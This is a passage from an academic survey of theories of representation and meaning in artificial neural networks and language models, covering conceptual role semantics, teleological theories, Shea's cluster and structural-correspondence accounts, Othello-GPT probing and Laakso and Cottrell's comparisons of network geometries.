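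Richmond doubts that scientists need to meet the challenge. Researchers who study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of heavenly bodies, say that its pin-and-slot part represents an irregularity in the moon's motion. This lets them use what they know about the moon as a model of the gears. The description is useful whether or not the part meets a philosopher's definition of representation. If Richmond is right, failing Ramsey's test wouldn't make talk of representations useless to people who study networks, though it would leave open whether the talk is literally true.

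### Meaning without reference in language models

A language model trained only on text never encounters a cat or a coconut. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model can't learn meanings. They imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on a conversation between two people on land. It could become very good at saying the right thing about coconuts and still be unable to pick one out from among other objects.

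Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this argument wrongly assumes that reference determines meaning. People understand "justice", which has no discernible referent, and "aphid-sized accordion", which refers to nothing that exists. Even an ordinary object like a postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or consist of a pheromone used by intelligent ants. Nobody who knows the word has thought of all these cases, so the referents can't fix the concept. The cases share a role, in which someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards arrived, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because the change in the concept of "payment" carried over to "stamp".

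If this is right, we have to work out what a language model means from how its internal states relate to one another. We can't determine it from the model's architecture, training data or objective. Piantadosi and Hill think text contains enough clues for a model to acquire the right relations, because human conceptual roles produced the text. Physicists inferred gravity from the moon's movements in much the same way, since gravity produced those movements. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. But people who didn't know that water is H₂O also lacked part of the role of "water", and their word still meant something.

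Some of the evidence they offer fits poorly with a theory of this kind, because it concerns geometry. For example, models trained on text recover much of the layout of human colour space, and researchers have translated between languages by lining up their word vectors. Such layouts show that the states are suited to play human-like roles, but not that they do play them, as the distance between cat and dog in the four-picture network illustrates. Success at answering questions and continuing stories is better evidence, because these tasks require a model to use many concepts together.

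Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, say more about how a vector could have a role. They rely on Church encoding, a technique from mathematical logic that makes the operations of one system mirror those of another. Most computer processors have no built-in fractions, but a programmer can store a fraction as a pair of whole numbers and define two operations:

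(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac, bd)

Nothing in the pair itself makes a the numerator and b the denominator. The operations do that, and it takes the right ones. Here are the results for (1, 2) and (1, 3) under both readings:

| Operation | Result | If a is the numerator | If b is the numerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| × | (1, 6) | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, correct | 2 × 3 = 6, correct |
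| + | (5, 6) | 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, correct | 2 + 3 = 6/5, wrong |

A system that only multiplied would leave it undetermined which number was which. Addition settles it.

The example also shows that distance can be a poor guide to what a vector stands for. The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) are √5 ≈ 2.24 apart but stand for the same number, while (1, 2) and (1, 3) are only 1 apart but stand for different numbers. Equal fractions do lie in the same direction from the origin, but we know to compare directions rather than distances only because we know what the operations do.

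Distance is even less informative in vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods for computing with symbols in the form of long vectors. Each symbol starts as a random vector. To record that George Washington was born in Virginia, we multiply their two vectors entry by entry. Dividing the product by Washington's vector then recovers Virginia's. With four entries, Virginia might be (1, −1, 1, −1) and Washington (1, 1, −1, −1). Their product is (1, −1, −1, 1), and dividing that by Washington gives Virginia's (1, −1, 1, −1). If the vectors are long enough, we can add many such products together and still recover each birthplace approximately. When each symbol has 10,000 random entries of 1 or −1, almost every pair of symbols is about 141 apart. Washington is no closer to another president than to Texas, and everything the system records about Washington depends on the multiplications.

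Piantadosi and colleagues count geometry, meaning distances and angles between vectors, as part of a vector's role, alongside the computations that use it. They note that random vectors lack the graded similarities that language models learn. How to combine geometry and computation is an open problem, and so is whether language models encode roles in this way at all. The paper makes a strong case that vectors can have conceptual roles, but a weaker one that the vectors in existing models do.

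### Holism

If every relation to other states contributes to a state's content, almost no two people share a concept. Someone who infers "dangerous" from "tiger" would mean something different by "tiger" from someone who doesn't. The problem is at least as bad for neural networks. One training step can slightly change most of the weights, and this changes the total role of almost every state, so the content of those states would change too.

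One reply is to count only a core of the role, but it is hard to say what belongs in the core. Block shows that definitions are not enough, because if we keep the inference from "cat" to "animal" and drop the one from "cat" to "probably able to purr", nothing distinguishes "cat" from "dog". Block takes a more promising proposal from the philosopher Paul Horwich, that the core consists of whichever rules of use explain the others. Researchers could at least investigate this in a network, since some features of its processing explain many of its outputs and others explain very few.

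Block prefers to replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, much as decision theorists replaced believing and not believing with degrees of belief. Two people's concepts of a tiger could then be similar enough for most purposes. Fodor and Lepore deny that anyone can explain similarity of meaning without already relying on sameness.

They also object that a phrase can have a role that the roles of its words don't account for. Someone who thinks that rattling snakes in particular are dangerous may infer danger from "This is a rattling snake" but not from "This is rattling" or "This is a snake". If meaning were total role, the meaning of the phrase wouldn't follow from the meanings of its words, and it would be hard to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard. The objection doesn't apply to those who count only a core of inferences as part of meaning, because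 they can leave this one out.

Churchland's state-space semantics is also holistic, so the problem of holism is no reason to prefer it. The problem is probably smallest for consumer-based theories. On these theories, the first hidden unit's content depends on one readout and one task, so adding an output for dogs doesn't change it.

### The link to the world

An account that mentions only relations among symbols seems to leave out what the symbols are about. Block reports that Fodor made this complaint about a computer-inspired version of the theory that stresses searching through stored data. It is as if "Napoleon won at Waterloo" meant a procedure for looking up those words in the New York Public Library, which would turn up more words but not Napoleon.

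We can interpret the same unit as computing different logical functions, depending on what its values stand for. Let a ReLU unit add two inputs and subtract 1, so that its activity is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 if either or both are 0. If 1 stands for true, the unit computes "and". If 1 stands for false, it computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. Describing more units of the same kind won't settle which interpretation is right, because we can reinterpret all of them together. It would help to know what the system does with a 1, such as whether it then acts as if the statement were true.

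Harman's roles already extend to such actions and to the things they affect. Block relies on the second factor, so Fodor and Lepore ask what holds the two together. Why couldn't a sentence have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" and be true only if 3 is a prime number? Block answers that anyone who believes in inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not both belong to meaning. His reply is fair, but it doesn't explain the connection. Teleological theories explain it better, since on Millikan's account the truth condition is whatever must hold for the consumer's response to succeed.

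There are fewer options for models trained on text. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a role, important for some concepts and not for others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another reply, from Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because their community has a history of using his name, and a model trained on that community's text may inherit the reference in a similar way. This reply is plausible for names. But it makes reference depend on how other people used the words, so it explains little about the model's internal vectors, which aren't part of any community's vocabulary.

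### Swampman

Theories that base meaning on history face their own problem case, which the philosopher Donald Davidson described in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. The duplicate, Swampman, walks, talks and seems to recognise friends. But it has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on a strict teleological theory none of its states represents anything. Conceptual role semantics, at least in Block's version, avoids this problem because Swampman's states have all the necessary internal roles.

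One defence of teleological theories is that our intuitions about Swampman carry little weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theories usually aim to describe the underlying nature of representation, and recognising beliefs doesn't make people experts on their nature, any more than recognising water makes them experts on its chemistry. Many philosophers had also already accepted, because of Putnam's two-planet thought experiment, that physical duplicates can differ in what their thoughts refer to. Swampman is a harder case, though, because teleological theories imply that his thoughts have no content at all.

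Landau and Keren prefer a concession by Nicholas Shea, whose later theory allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution. On this account, Swampman's states acquire settled content only as Swampman interacts with the world, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success. A trained network's states can therefore have content even though the network has no ancestors.

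Even with this concession, a historical theory has an odd consequence. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained network. The two networks would give the same output for every input, and the same account of their weights would explain how. Yet the theory would count the trained network's states as representations but not yet the random network's. The training history does add a standard of correctness. When the trained network labels the shaggy car "animal", it fails at what training selected it to do. The same label from the random network is not an error unless someone has given that network a task.

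## Geometry that the network exploits: the combined view

A training history gives a network a standard of correctness, but it doesn't explain why trained networks are so often right about inputs they weren't trained on. The philosopher Nicholas Shea starts from those successes. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), he turned Churchland's state-space semantics into a theory of clusters, and he later developed a more general theory of the relations that a system exploits. In both theories, structure among internal states matters to their content because of what it helps the system do.

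### Clusters as vehicles

Anyone with a full list of a network's weights can predict its output for any input. But two networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights usually end up with weights that have no obvious similarity, so neither list shows what the networks have in common. Shea wants a description that ignores such differences, still captures the mechanism, and helps explain why the networks succeed on new inputs.

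Many researchers look for this description in single units. They find the inputs that excite a unit most, ask what these have in common, and treat the whole vector as a combination of the units' contents. Shea thinks units are the wrong vehicles. The inputs that excite a unit are often so varied that its content becomes a long list joined by "or". Adding or removing one unit changes the content of every vector in the layer. And two networks rarely divide the work among their units in the same way, so the contents found in one rarely turn up in another.

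Shea's vehicles are clusters of hidden vectors. To find them, a researcher freezes the weights after training, runs the training examples through the network, and records the hidden vector for each example that the network classifies correctly. The researcher then measures the distance between every pair of vectors and groups those that are close to one another and far from the rest. Only relative distances matter, so rescaling the whole space doesn't change the clusters. In the four-picture network, this method gives one cluster for the animals and one for the machines.

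Shea compares this grouping with the way engineers describe a digital computer. They might count every voltage up to 1.4 volts as a 0 and every higher voltage as a 1. Likewise, all the vectors in a cluster count as the same vehicle. Where later processing responds to a vector's position within its cluster, Shea adds a finer level of description.

A cluster doesn't have content just because a researcher can find it. Shea sets four conditions:

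1. The network correctly classifies new inputs that differ from all its training examples.
2. The hidden vectors for these inputs fall into existing clusters.
3. They do so because the new inputs share a property with the training examples in those clusters.
4. That property is relevant to the network's task.

The new inputs are different lists of numbers from the old ones, so an explanation of the network's success has to cite something in the world that the inputs share. If all four conditions hold, the cluster tracks that shared feature. Shea contrasts this with a story about an unpublished result, in which a network learned to tell photographs with tanks from photographs without them, then failed badly on a new batch. The photographer had taken all the tank pictures in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to respond to the light.

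Shea's rule for what a cluster represents works by elimination. It starts with the properties common to all the inputs whose vectors fall in the cluster. It keeps those that bear on whether an input has the property the outputs stand for, because they are causally connected with that property or partly constitute it. Of these, it keeps only the ones that distinguish the cluster's inputs from those of the layer's other clusters. The cluster represents the current input as having the remaining property, which may differ from anything in the outputs. For example, Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to answer questions about how people in a family were related, and its hidden layer came to distinguish those people by age and nationality, which the training data had not specified.

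More than one property can survive the elimination. For the cluster that contains cat and dog, "animal" and "furry" both pass every step. Shea excludes artificial properties, such as "furry or made of cheese", because they play no part in laws of nature, but that doesn't exclude "furry".

A cluster misrepresents a new input that falls within it but lacks the cluster's property. The output will then usually be wrong too, though not always. Suppose a hidden layer sorts letters into vowels and consonants before the network outputs a sound for each letter. The layer might place a vowel among the consonants, and the network might still produce the right sound by luck. On Shea's theory, the hidden layer has misrepresented the vowel even though the output is correct.

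In the theory Shea (2007) defends in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, geometry identifies the vehicles, while the inputs and outputs determine what they represent. Geometry alone doesn't determine content, because we have to know what the outputs stand for to know which properties are relevant to the task. The modeller decided this by choosing one output to stand for mines and another for rocks, and trained the network accordingly. Shea accepts that this makes the hidden layer's content derivative, and suggests that in an animal, evolved purposes could take the modeller's place.

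### What nearness guarantees

Shea also argues that clusters are part of the mechanism, not just a convenience for researchers. On this argument, whatever the weights are, vectors that are close together in one layer are treated similarly by the next, and only closeness can ensure this. Closeness limits how much a single output's totals for two vectors can differ. This limit extends to a whole layer, and it shows how far Shea's claim about similar treatment is true.

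Let W be the matrix of weights from the hidden layer to the next layer. For two hidden vectors **a** and **b**, the weighted sums differ by W**a** − W**b** = W(**a** − **b**). The norm of W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector, so

|W**a** − W**b**| ≤ ‖W‖ × |**a** − **b**|

When the four-picture network has an extra output for dogs, W has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), and its norm is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. Cat and dog are 1.2 apart, so their pairs of totals can differ by at most about 2.9. The actual difference between the totals is 1.2.

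Large weights loosen the bound. If an engineer multiplied the original readout weights and the threshold by 100, every picture would keep its label, but two vectors 0.02 apart could have totals that differ by 2. Depth loosens the bound further, because the norms of successive layers multiply. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, but ten layers with a norm of 2 each could turn a gap of 0.01 into a gap of about 10. Even when two totals are nearly equal, they can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, which is why (0.99, 0) and (1.01, 0) get different labels in the four-picture network. Shea's guarantee is therefore a reasonable approximation for vectors well inside a cluster when the weights are moderate, but it doesn't hold for all weights.

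Vectors don't have to be close to be treated similarly either, since the difference between cat and dog has no effect on the original readout. Any layer with more units than the next one has directions in which its vectors can differ without affecting the next layer. NETtalk had 80 hidden units and 26 outputs, so two hidden vectors could differ in at least 54 independent directions without any effect on the output.

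Shea acknowledges that weights can bring distant vectors together. At some stage they have to, since inputs of the same category often start far apart. The claim is more plausible as one about what we can infer. If all we know about the weights is that they are not huge, closeness is our only reason to expect two vectors to have similar effects. But a trained network's particular weights can make some distances irrelevant.

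This is a problem for clusters based on ordinary distance. Suppose the second unit put the dog at (2, 50). The cat, at (2, 0), would then cluster with the car and the truck, leaving the dog on its own. Every label would still be correct. But no natural property relevant to the task unites a cat, a car and a truck, so under Shea's rule that cluster would have no content, even though the layer's first unit sorts the pictures perfectly.

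One repair is to measure distance after the readout has applied its weights, |W(**a** − **b**)|. On this measure, cat and dog are both at 2, and car and truck are both at 0. By ordinary distance, the car under the shaggy cover, at (1.1, 2), was closer to the uncovered car than to the dog, which suggested that the hidden layer had represented it correctly. By the new measure, it is 0.9 from the animals and 1.1 from the machines, so it belongs with the animals, and the hidden layer misrepresents it. The network also labels it an animal, but only because the threshold is halfway between the clusters. With a threshold of 1.5, the network would label the shaggy car correctly even though it would still be nearer to the animals, so the new measure is also only a rough guide to what the readout does.

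### Correspondences that a system uses

Shea's later theory, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), starts with relations between inner states and the world, not with clusters or distances. On this theory, content rests on the relations that a system exploits in performing its functions. These functions are outcomes that the system reaches robustly, from different starting points, and that a process such as evolution or learning has stabilised. Some of the relations are correlations, such as the one between the first hidden unit and animals. Others are structural correspondences, in which relations among the inner states match relations among things in the world.

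More exactly, a relation V among vehicles corresponds to a relation H among things in the world if some function f assigns a thing to each vehicle in such a way that, for any two vehicles v₁ and v₂,

V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

On a map, V might be "within 5 centimetres of" and H "within 5 kilometres of".

Correspondences are easy to find. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes. We can define a relation that holds between the eagle call and each of the others, and between the leopard call and the snake call, and it will correspond exactly to "higher than". Three predators form six ordered pairs, so 2⁶ = 64 relations could hold between different predators, and every one of them has a counterpart among the calls. The monkeys use the correlation between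 each call and its predator, but none of these correspondences. A monkey that hears the eagle call responds to how it sounds, without comparing it with the other calls.

Rats seem to plan routes using place cells, which are in a part of the brain called the hippocampus. As a rat explores, learning links the cells for neighbouring places, so that activity in one tends to set off activity in the next. Activity can then run along these links before the rat moves. Suppose the rat is at N and there is food at T. One chain of linked cells goes from N through C to T, and another goes through A and B to T. If every step takes the same time, activity along the chain through C reaches T's cell first, and the rat takes that route. Researchers have proposed several models of how the brain might do this, but all of them require the links between cells to match the layout of the places. Shea concludes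 that activity passing from one cell to another represents that the two places are close together.

Shea calls a structural correspondence exploitable if processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles and the corresponding relation in the world matters to the system's functions. The links between place cells meet both conditions, since processing treats every link as one step, whichever cells it joins, and short routes matter to a hungry rat. The cells' physical positions in the hippocampus wouldn't qualify even if they matched the layout of the maze, because later processing depends on how the cells are connected, not on where they are.

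An exploitable correspondence fixes content when it actually helps explain how the system performs its functions. Other things can fix content too. If someone prints a list of names and stipulates that larger type means a taller person, the sizes represent heights because of the stipulation.

### Resemblance and its causal relevance

Many philosophers hold some version of this view. Artiga (2026) lists Churchland, Ramsey, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie among its defenders, and cites Gualtiero Piccinini, who in 2018 called it an emerging consensus. Facchin likewise groups Churchland's late work with Shea's. These philosophers disagree about how much resemblance can do by itself.

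For O'Brien and Opie, one system structurally resembles another when physical relations among its parts preserve some of the relations among the other's parts, even if the parts themselves look nothing alike. In a mercury thermometer, a taller column corresponds to a higher temperature. Similarly, the distances between hidden vectors could preserve the order of similarity among faces. This idea is attractive partly because the arrangement of the vehicles can affect behaviour directly, whereas a state's history is over by the time the state has any effects.

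But a city resembles its map as much as the map resembles the city, and the city doesn't represent the map. Resemblances are also nearly as easy to find as the correspondences among the vervets' calls, though requiring physical relations probably excludes the most artificial ones.

Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that structural representations must also be causally relevant. Wu (2026) explains their requirement in *Map Users and Mapmakers* as saying that a system must be able to use the structure, beyond the structure merely resembling its target. A natural test is to degrade the resemblance and see whether the system succeeds less often. Scrambling some of the links between a rat's place cells should make the rat choose longer routes, and scrambling more links should make its choices worse. The height correspondence among the vervets' calls would fail this test,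 because each call has its effect on a listener regardless of how it compares with the others.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also wanted to separate structural representations from detectors, which simply respond when something is present. The distinction is not entirely clear, because a detector with many levels, such as a thermometer, also preserves an order. Some philosophers therefore add that a system must be able to use the representation when its target is absent, and to detect its own errors. A rat can mentally rehearse a route before taking it and can discover from a missing reward that something was wrong, but a network that sorts pictures in a single pass can't do either.

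### Applying the conditions to artificial networks

Yetman applies an account of this kind to language models. The first of its four conditions is that a state carries information about a feature. Yetman measures this information as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If the four pictures are equally likely, the uncertainty about whether one shows an animal is 1 bit. The activity of either hidden unit removes all of this uncertainty, so each unit carries 1 bit, although the network uses only one.

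Yetman and Shea differ over what counts as exploitable. Yetman takes the success of a simple probe as sufficient evidence, reasoning that a large network can learn anything a small linear one can. By that test, the information in the second hidden unit is exploitable. Shea calls a correspondence exploitable only if processing is already sensitive to the relevant relation, and potentially exploitable if the system could easily become sensitive to it. Shea's stricter usage seems better for explaining what a network does now, since this network can't use its second unit until someone changes the weights.

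Shea and Yetman also disagree about success. Shea holds that correct representation explains successful behaviour and incorrect representation explains failure. Yetman objects that someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will fail reliably but still have a map. This disagreement matters less for trained networks, because the two accounts differ only for a system that has never succeeded at anything. Suppose an engineer reversed the readout of a trained animal classifier, so that it called every animal a machine. Shea could say that the hidden states got their content from the successes that training had stabilised before the reversal.

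Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from transcripts of games, with no information about the board or the rules. Its moves were legal 99.98% of the time even when the training set left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. Other researchers then found directions in its activation space that indicate whether a square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they added a vector that flipped one square in the network's representation of the board, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

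This is strong evidence that later processing uses those directions, but it doesn't show that the network exploits a structural correspondence. The directions could work as 64 separate detectors, one for each square, much as each vervet call corresponds to one predator. Othello's rules depend on which squares are neighbours, so the network must encode the arrangement of the board somewhere, but it might do so in its weights rather than in how the directions are related.

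Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested the role of structure more directly, in an experiment that Yetman also discusses. They gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, which gave each name a new code but kept the relations between colours the same, the model scored 36%. When they shuffled the pairs at random, it scored only 13%. So the model's success depended on the relations between colours, not on memorised pairs. But this evidence is behavioural, and Yetman argues that behaviour alone can't establish whether a system uses a representation.

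Baker and colleagues distinguish three standards of representation: as information, as usable and as used. They rank none above the others, because each suits different research. The distances between a layer's vectors show what is usable, since they are enough to predict how well a linear readout could sort the inputs into any two groups. Interventions show what is used, as do experiments that feed one network's activations into another's later layers. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers placed their published work at a less demanding standard than their thinking about representation, and nobody did the reverse.

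On this scheme, a structure that preserves relations in the world can count as a representation before anything exploits it. One reason to allow this is that requiring actual use would exclude states that matter for learning. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't yet respond to its meaning, but the memory may help when they learn the language. This is a good reason to study unused structure, but a weaker reason to say that the structure already has content for the learner, because what the phrase comes to mean to them depends on what they learn later.

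Wu assumes that a system has a map with definite content and uses it, then asks what else the system must be able to do. Two systems could have the same accurate record of the connections between six places and the same procedure for searching it. Both could find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about, because the procedure works on any accurate record. If both then received reports on all 15 possible connections in a new environment, one might update its record while the other kept the old one. No question about the old environment, however difficult, could have revealed this difference. Wu therefore accepts that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to predict moves, but does not accept that this shows it could learn another game from examples.

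Wu's example also helps with a dispute about whether representation depends on the task. Harding ties representation to a particular task, and Baker and colleagues think the representations we should attribute to a system depend on which tasks we want to explain. Yetman replies that a map of Toronto should help explain any journey in the city. Wu's example supports Yetman where one procedure covers all the tasks, as the search procedure covers every route. It doesn't support extending the explanation to making new maps.

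### Is this functional role under another name?

A defender of functional role could object that the combined view makes geometry redundant. Shea requires that processing be sensitive to a relation and that the relation help the system perform its functions. Both requirements concern functional role. Once we know they are met, the objection goes, saying that the relation also corresponds to something adds nothing.

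The objection is right that a relation among vehicles is relevant to content only because of what the system does with it. Distances in activation space therefore matter only when later layers respond to them. The bound on downstream differences allows later layers to do so but doesn't require it. Even Shea's best example relies on links between cells rather than distances between activation vectors.

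But a system can be sensitive to a relation that no longer matches anything. Suppose someone rearranges the walls of the rat's maze overnight. The rat still has the same place cells with the same links, and it chooses routes in the same way, but its choices are now bad because the links don't match the new layout. An account of roles that stops at the surface of the body, as Block's does, would describe the rat's states in the same way on both days. To explain why the rat succeeded yesterday and fails today, we have to mention whether the links match the maze.

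A teleological theory can also explain the failure, since it refers to the conditions in which the cells' activity used to help the rat. It has more trouble with new combinations, because a rat may plan a route it has never taken, and that sequence of activity has no history of success. Unlike an alarm call, a single place cell's activity during planning also has no obvious consumer. The sequence represents a particular route because each cell stands for a place and each link for a step between neighbouring places. A teleological theorist could adopt this rule, but the theory would then include a structural correspondence.

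The combined view is probably a kind of functional theory. It adds the claim that in some systems, a match between the relations among vectors and the relations among the things they represent explains successes that a list of separate causes and effects would not. Researchers can test this claim on a particular network by changing the relations among its vectors while preserving what each vector indicates on its own. If performance doesn't suffer, the network wasn't using the match.

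## Whether two different networks can share a meaning

Two people can both have the concept of a dog even though their brains have different numbers of neurons, connected in different ways. Two artificial networks with different weights should also be able to share a concept. This is hardest to explain on the geometric view, according to which a vector's content is its position in an activation space. Vectors in two networks have positions in two different spaces, so we need some way of telling when those positions are the same.

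Fodor and Lepore raised this problem against Churchland in exchanges that began in 1992. One reply was a method for measuring how similar two networks' geometries are. Researchers now use closely related methods to compare language models with image models, and artificial networks with brains.

### Three questions about dimensions

Fodor and Lepore mainly criticized the early version of state-space semantics, in which the axes have meanings. They asked Churchland three questions about those axes.

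Distances in a vector space depend on which dimensions we choose, and nothing in the geometry favours one choice over another. We can place the typical apple near red in a space of colours, or typical red near apples in a space of fruits. If we replaced nose width in Churchland's face space with the body weight of the face's owner, nearness would no longer predict which faces look alike. We could avoid choosing by giving every concept its own dimension, but then the theory wouldn't explain how concepts are related. Fodor and Lepore suspected that Churchland was tacitly allowing only sensory properties as dimensions, which would bring back a form of empiricism that neither side wanted.

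Churchland's account needs to explain what gives the dimensions their meaning. If a concept is the concept of an apple partly because of its position on the redness dimension, then the position of apples on that dimension can't be what makes it represent redness. Defining the dimension by its position in a further space raises the same question about that space's dimensions. Churchland could answer that causes give the dimensions their meaning, but then causes might fix the content of "dog" as well as "red".

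The theory doesn't define a distance between points in different spaces, so it gives no way to compare concepts when one space has a dimension that the other lacks. For example, if you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara, your space has a dimension that mine lacks. The theory also has no rule for how far apart our concepts are when we weight shared dimensions differently. You might think that philosophers need to be well read and engineers don't, while I think the opposite.

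Fodor and Lepore think that theories based on inference face the same three problems, so these questions don't come from a rival theory of functional role. Fodor's own account ties a state's content to a causal link with the thing it represents. As Shea explains, many things can activate a state, but one link is basic because the others depend on it and it doesn't depend on them. For example, a horse in poor light activates the dog state only because dogs activate it.

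Churchland could say that two people need only similar concepts, not identical ones. Fodor and Lepore doubt that similarity can replace sameness. Being in a deathbed coma is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. An imitation diamond is similar to a diamond, but wanting a diamond doesn't explain why someone would buy an imitation. Any two things are similar in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal.

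### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell answered the third question by comparing distances between hidden vectors rather than individual dimensions. They gave both networks the same m inputs, recorded the hidden vector for each, and listed the m(m − 1)/2 distances between pairs of vectors in each network. They then measured the similarity of the two geometries by the correlation between the lists. Rotating, shifting or reflecting a space doesn't change its distances, and correlation ignores differences in overall scale.

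In *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, Calvo Garzón (1999) reproduces a small example of theirs. A network with one hidden unit represents three things, A, B and C, as 0, 50 and 100. A network with two hidden units represents them as (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The distances AB, AC and BC are 50, 100 and 50 in the first network and about 42, 80 and 58 in the second. The two sets of distances have a correlation of about 0.91, even though the spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

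For the main experiment, Laakso and Cottrell used measurements of the light reflected by 627 colour samples. They trained networks with three hidden units to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they thought of as the sense organs of four different species:

| Encoding | Input units | What the units carry |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Brightness at 12 wavelengths, scaled from 0 to 1 |
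| Binary | 96 | The same 12 readings, each as eight binary digits |
| Gaussian | 60 | The same 12 readings, each as a bump of activity across five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The digits of the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627 |

They trained five networks on each encoding, starting from different random weights, and compared every pair of networks using 196,251 distances from each. Correlations were above 0.87 for pairs with the same encoding. For pairs with different encodings, they were above 0.8, or somewhat lower if one network used the sequential encoding.

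In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Those with three or more had very similar geometries, with an average correlation of 0.934 for both the real encoding and a version of the sequential encoding. So once a network had enough units to learn the task, the number of dimensions made almost no difference to its geometry. Fodor and Lepore had thought a theory like Churchland's couldn't allow for this.

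### Where the similarity came from

The result for different "species" is only weak evidence that very different senses lead to the same geometry, because three of the encodings were already alike. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the inputs to differ, but found that distances in the real and gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and that the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. Only the sequential encoding was very different, and in the second experiment, networks trained on it had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks trained on the real encoding. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this low correlation to shorter training, which may be right, but the evidence is still weak without a higher one. Even the sequential encoding carried some information about the answers, because the samples were listed by colour, with 115 reds first and then 120 yellows.

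Training rearranged the samples in the hidden layers, though, and in much the same way each time. In the second experiment, the correlation between hidden distances and input distances averaged only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one.

The labels are an obvious source of the common arrangement. Every network had to sort the same samples into the same five categories, and this alone can produce a high score. Suppose two networks each put all the samples of a category at a single point, and the five categories are equally large. About a fifth of all pairs then belong to the same category and have distance 0. Let the distances between categories average 1 in each network, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and be unrelated across the two networks. The covariance of the two lists of distances is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the variance of each list is 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.192.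 The correlation is therefore 0.16/0.192 ≈ 0.83, even though knowing whether red is closer to purple or to green in one network wouldn't help predict which is closer in the other.

Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, found something very like this in practice. Townsend repeated the colour experiments with similar results, then trained networks to recognise people from two sets of photographs, one with ten people and the other with fifteen. As well as correlating the distances between all the hidden vectors, Townsend averaged the vectors for each person and correlated the distances between the averages:

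| Hidden units | Photographs | All vectors | Averages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ten people | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 80 | Fifteen people | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 5 to 25 | Ten people | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 25 | Fifteen people | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The smaller networks were also accurate, and by Laakso and Cottrell's measure they were quite similar. But the arrangement of the people in one network was almost unrelated to their arrangement in another. This is a serious problem for using the measure to defend Churchland, because he thinks the arrangement of prototypes fixes their content. Colour seems to be a better case for him, because Townsend's colour networks developed consistent arrangements that also matched human judgements of colour similarity.

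Laakso and Cottrell changed their measure in a longer paper in 2000. As Shea describes it, they ranked all the pairs of samples in each network from closest to most distant and compared the rankings. Scores range from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. All the networks with at least three hidden units again scored high, but the input encodings did not. Ranking removes the effect of a few very large distances but not the effect of the labels, since pairs from the same category will tend to come first in every network's ranking.

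### Similar states without similar contents

Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that Laakso and Cottrell's experiments did not answer their question, which was how people with different beliefs can have concepts with similar contents. The experiments showed how systems with different numbers of units can be in similar neural states. Each dimension of a neural space is a neuron or unit, and a position on it is a level of activity, whereas each dimension of a semantic space is a property, and a position on it is something the thinker believes. Churchland therefore needed an argument that similar neural states have similar contents, but Fodor and Lepore thought he had simply confused the two kinds of space.

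They illustrated the gap with the concept of a rock. In their example, my semantic space has only three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Your space has the same three, and rocks have the same position on them in both spaces. But yours also has dimensions for how alive and how abstract things are, and you think rocks are more alive than turtles and about as abstract as numbers. My space fits inside yours, yet it would be odd to say that we have the same concept of a rock.

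The example works against Churchland's suggestion that we can compare two spaces by finding a copy of the smaller one inside the larger. It works less well against the distance measure, which uses the whole of each space. Your extra beliefs would change the distances from rocks to turtles and numbers, and this would lower the correlation. So the measure can detect the difference that Fodor and Lepore describe if distances between hidden activations reflect beliefs, which is the assumption they were asking Churchland to defend.

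In their other example, a pattern of activity in a group of neurons causes an animal to flee. If a larger brain contains the same group, with the same connections among its members, the same pattern may not make the animal flee, because its effects also depend on how the group is connected to other neurons. It may have no function at all. If we classify brain states by their functions, the two patterns are different types of brain state.

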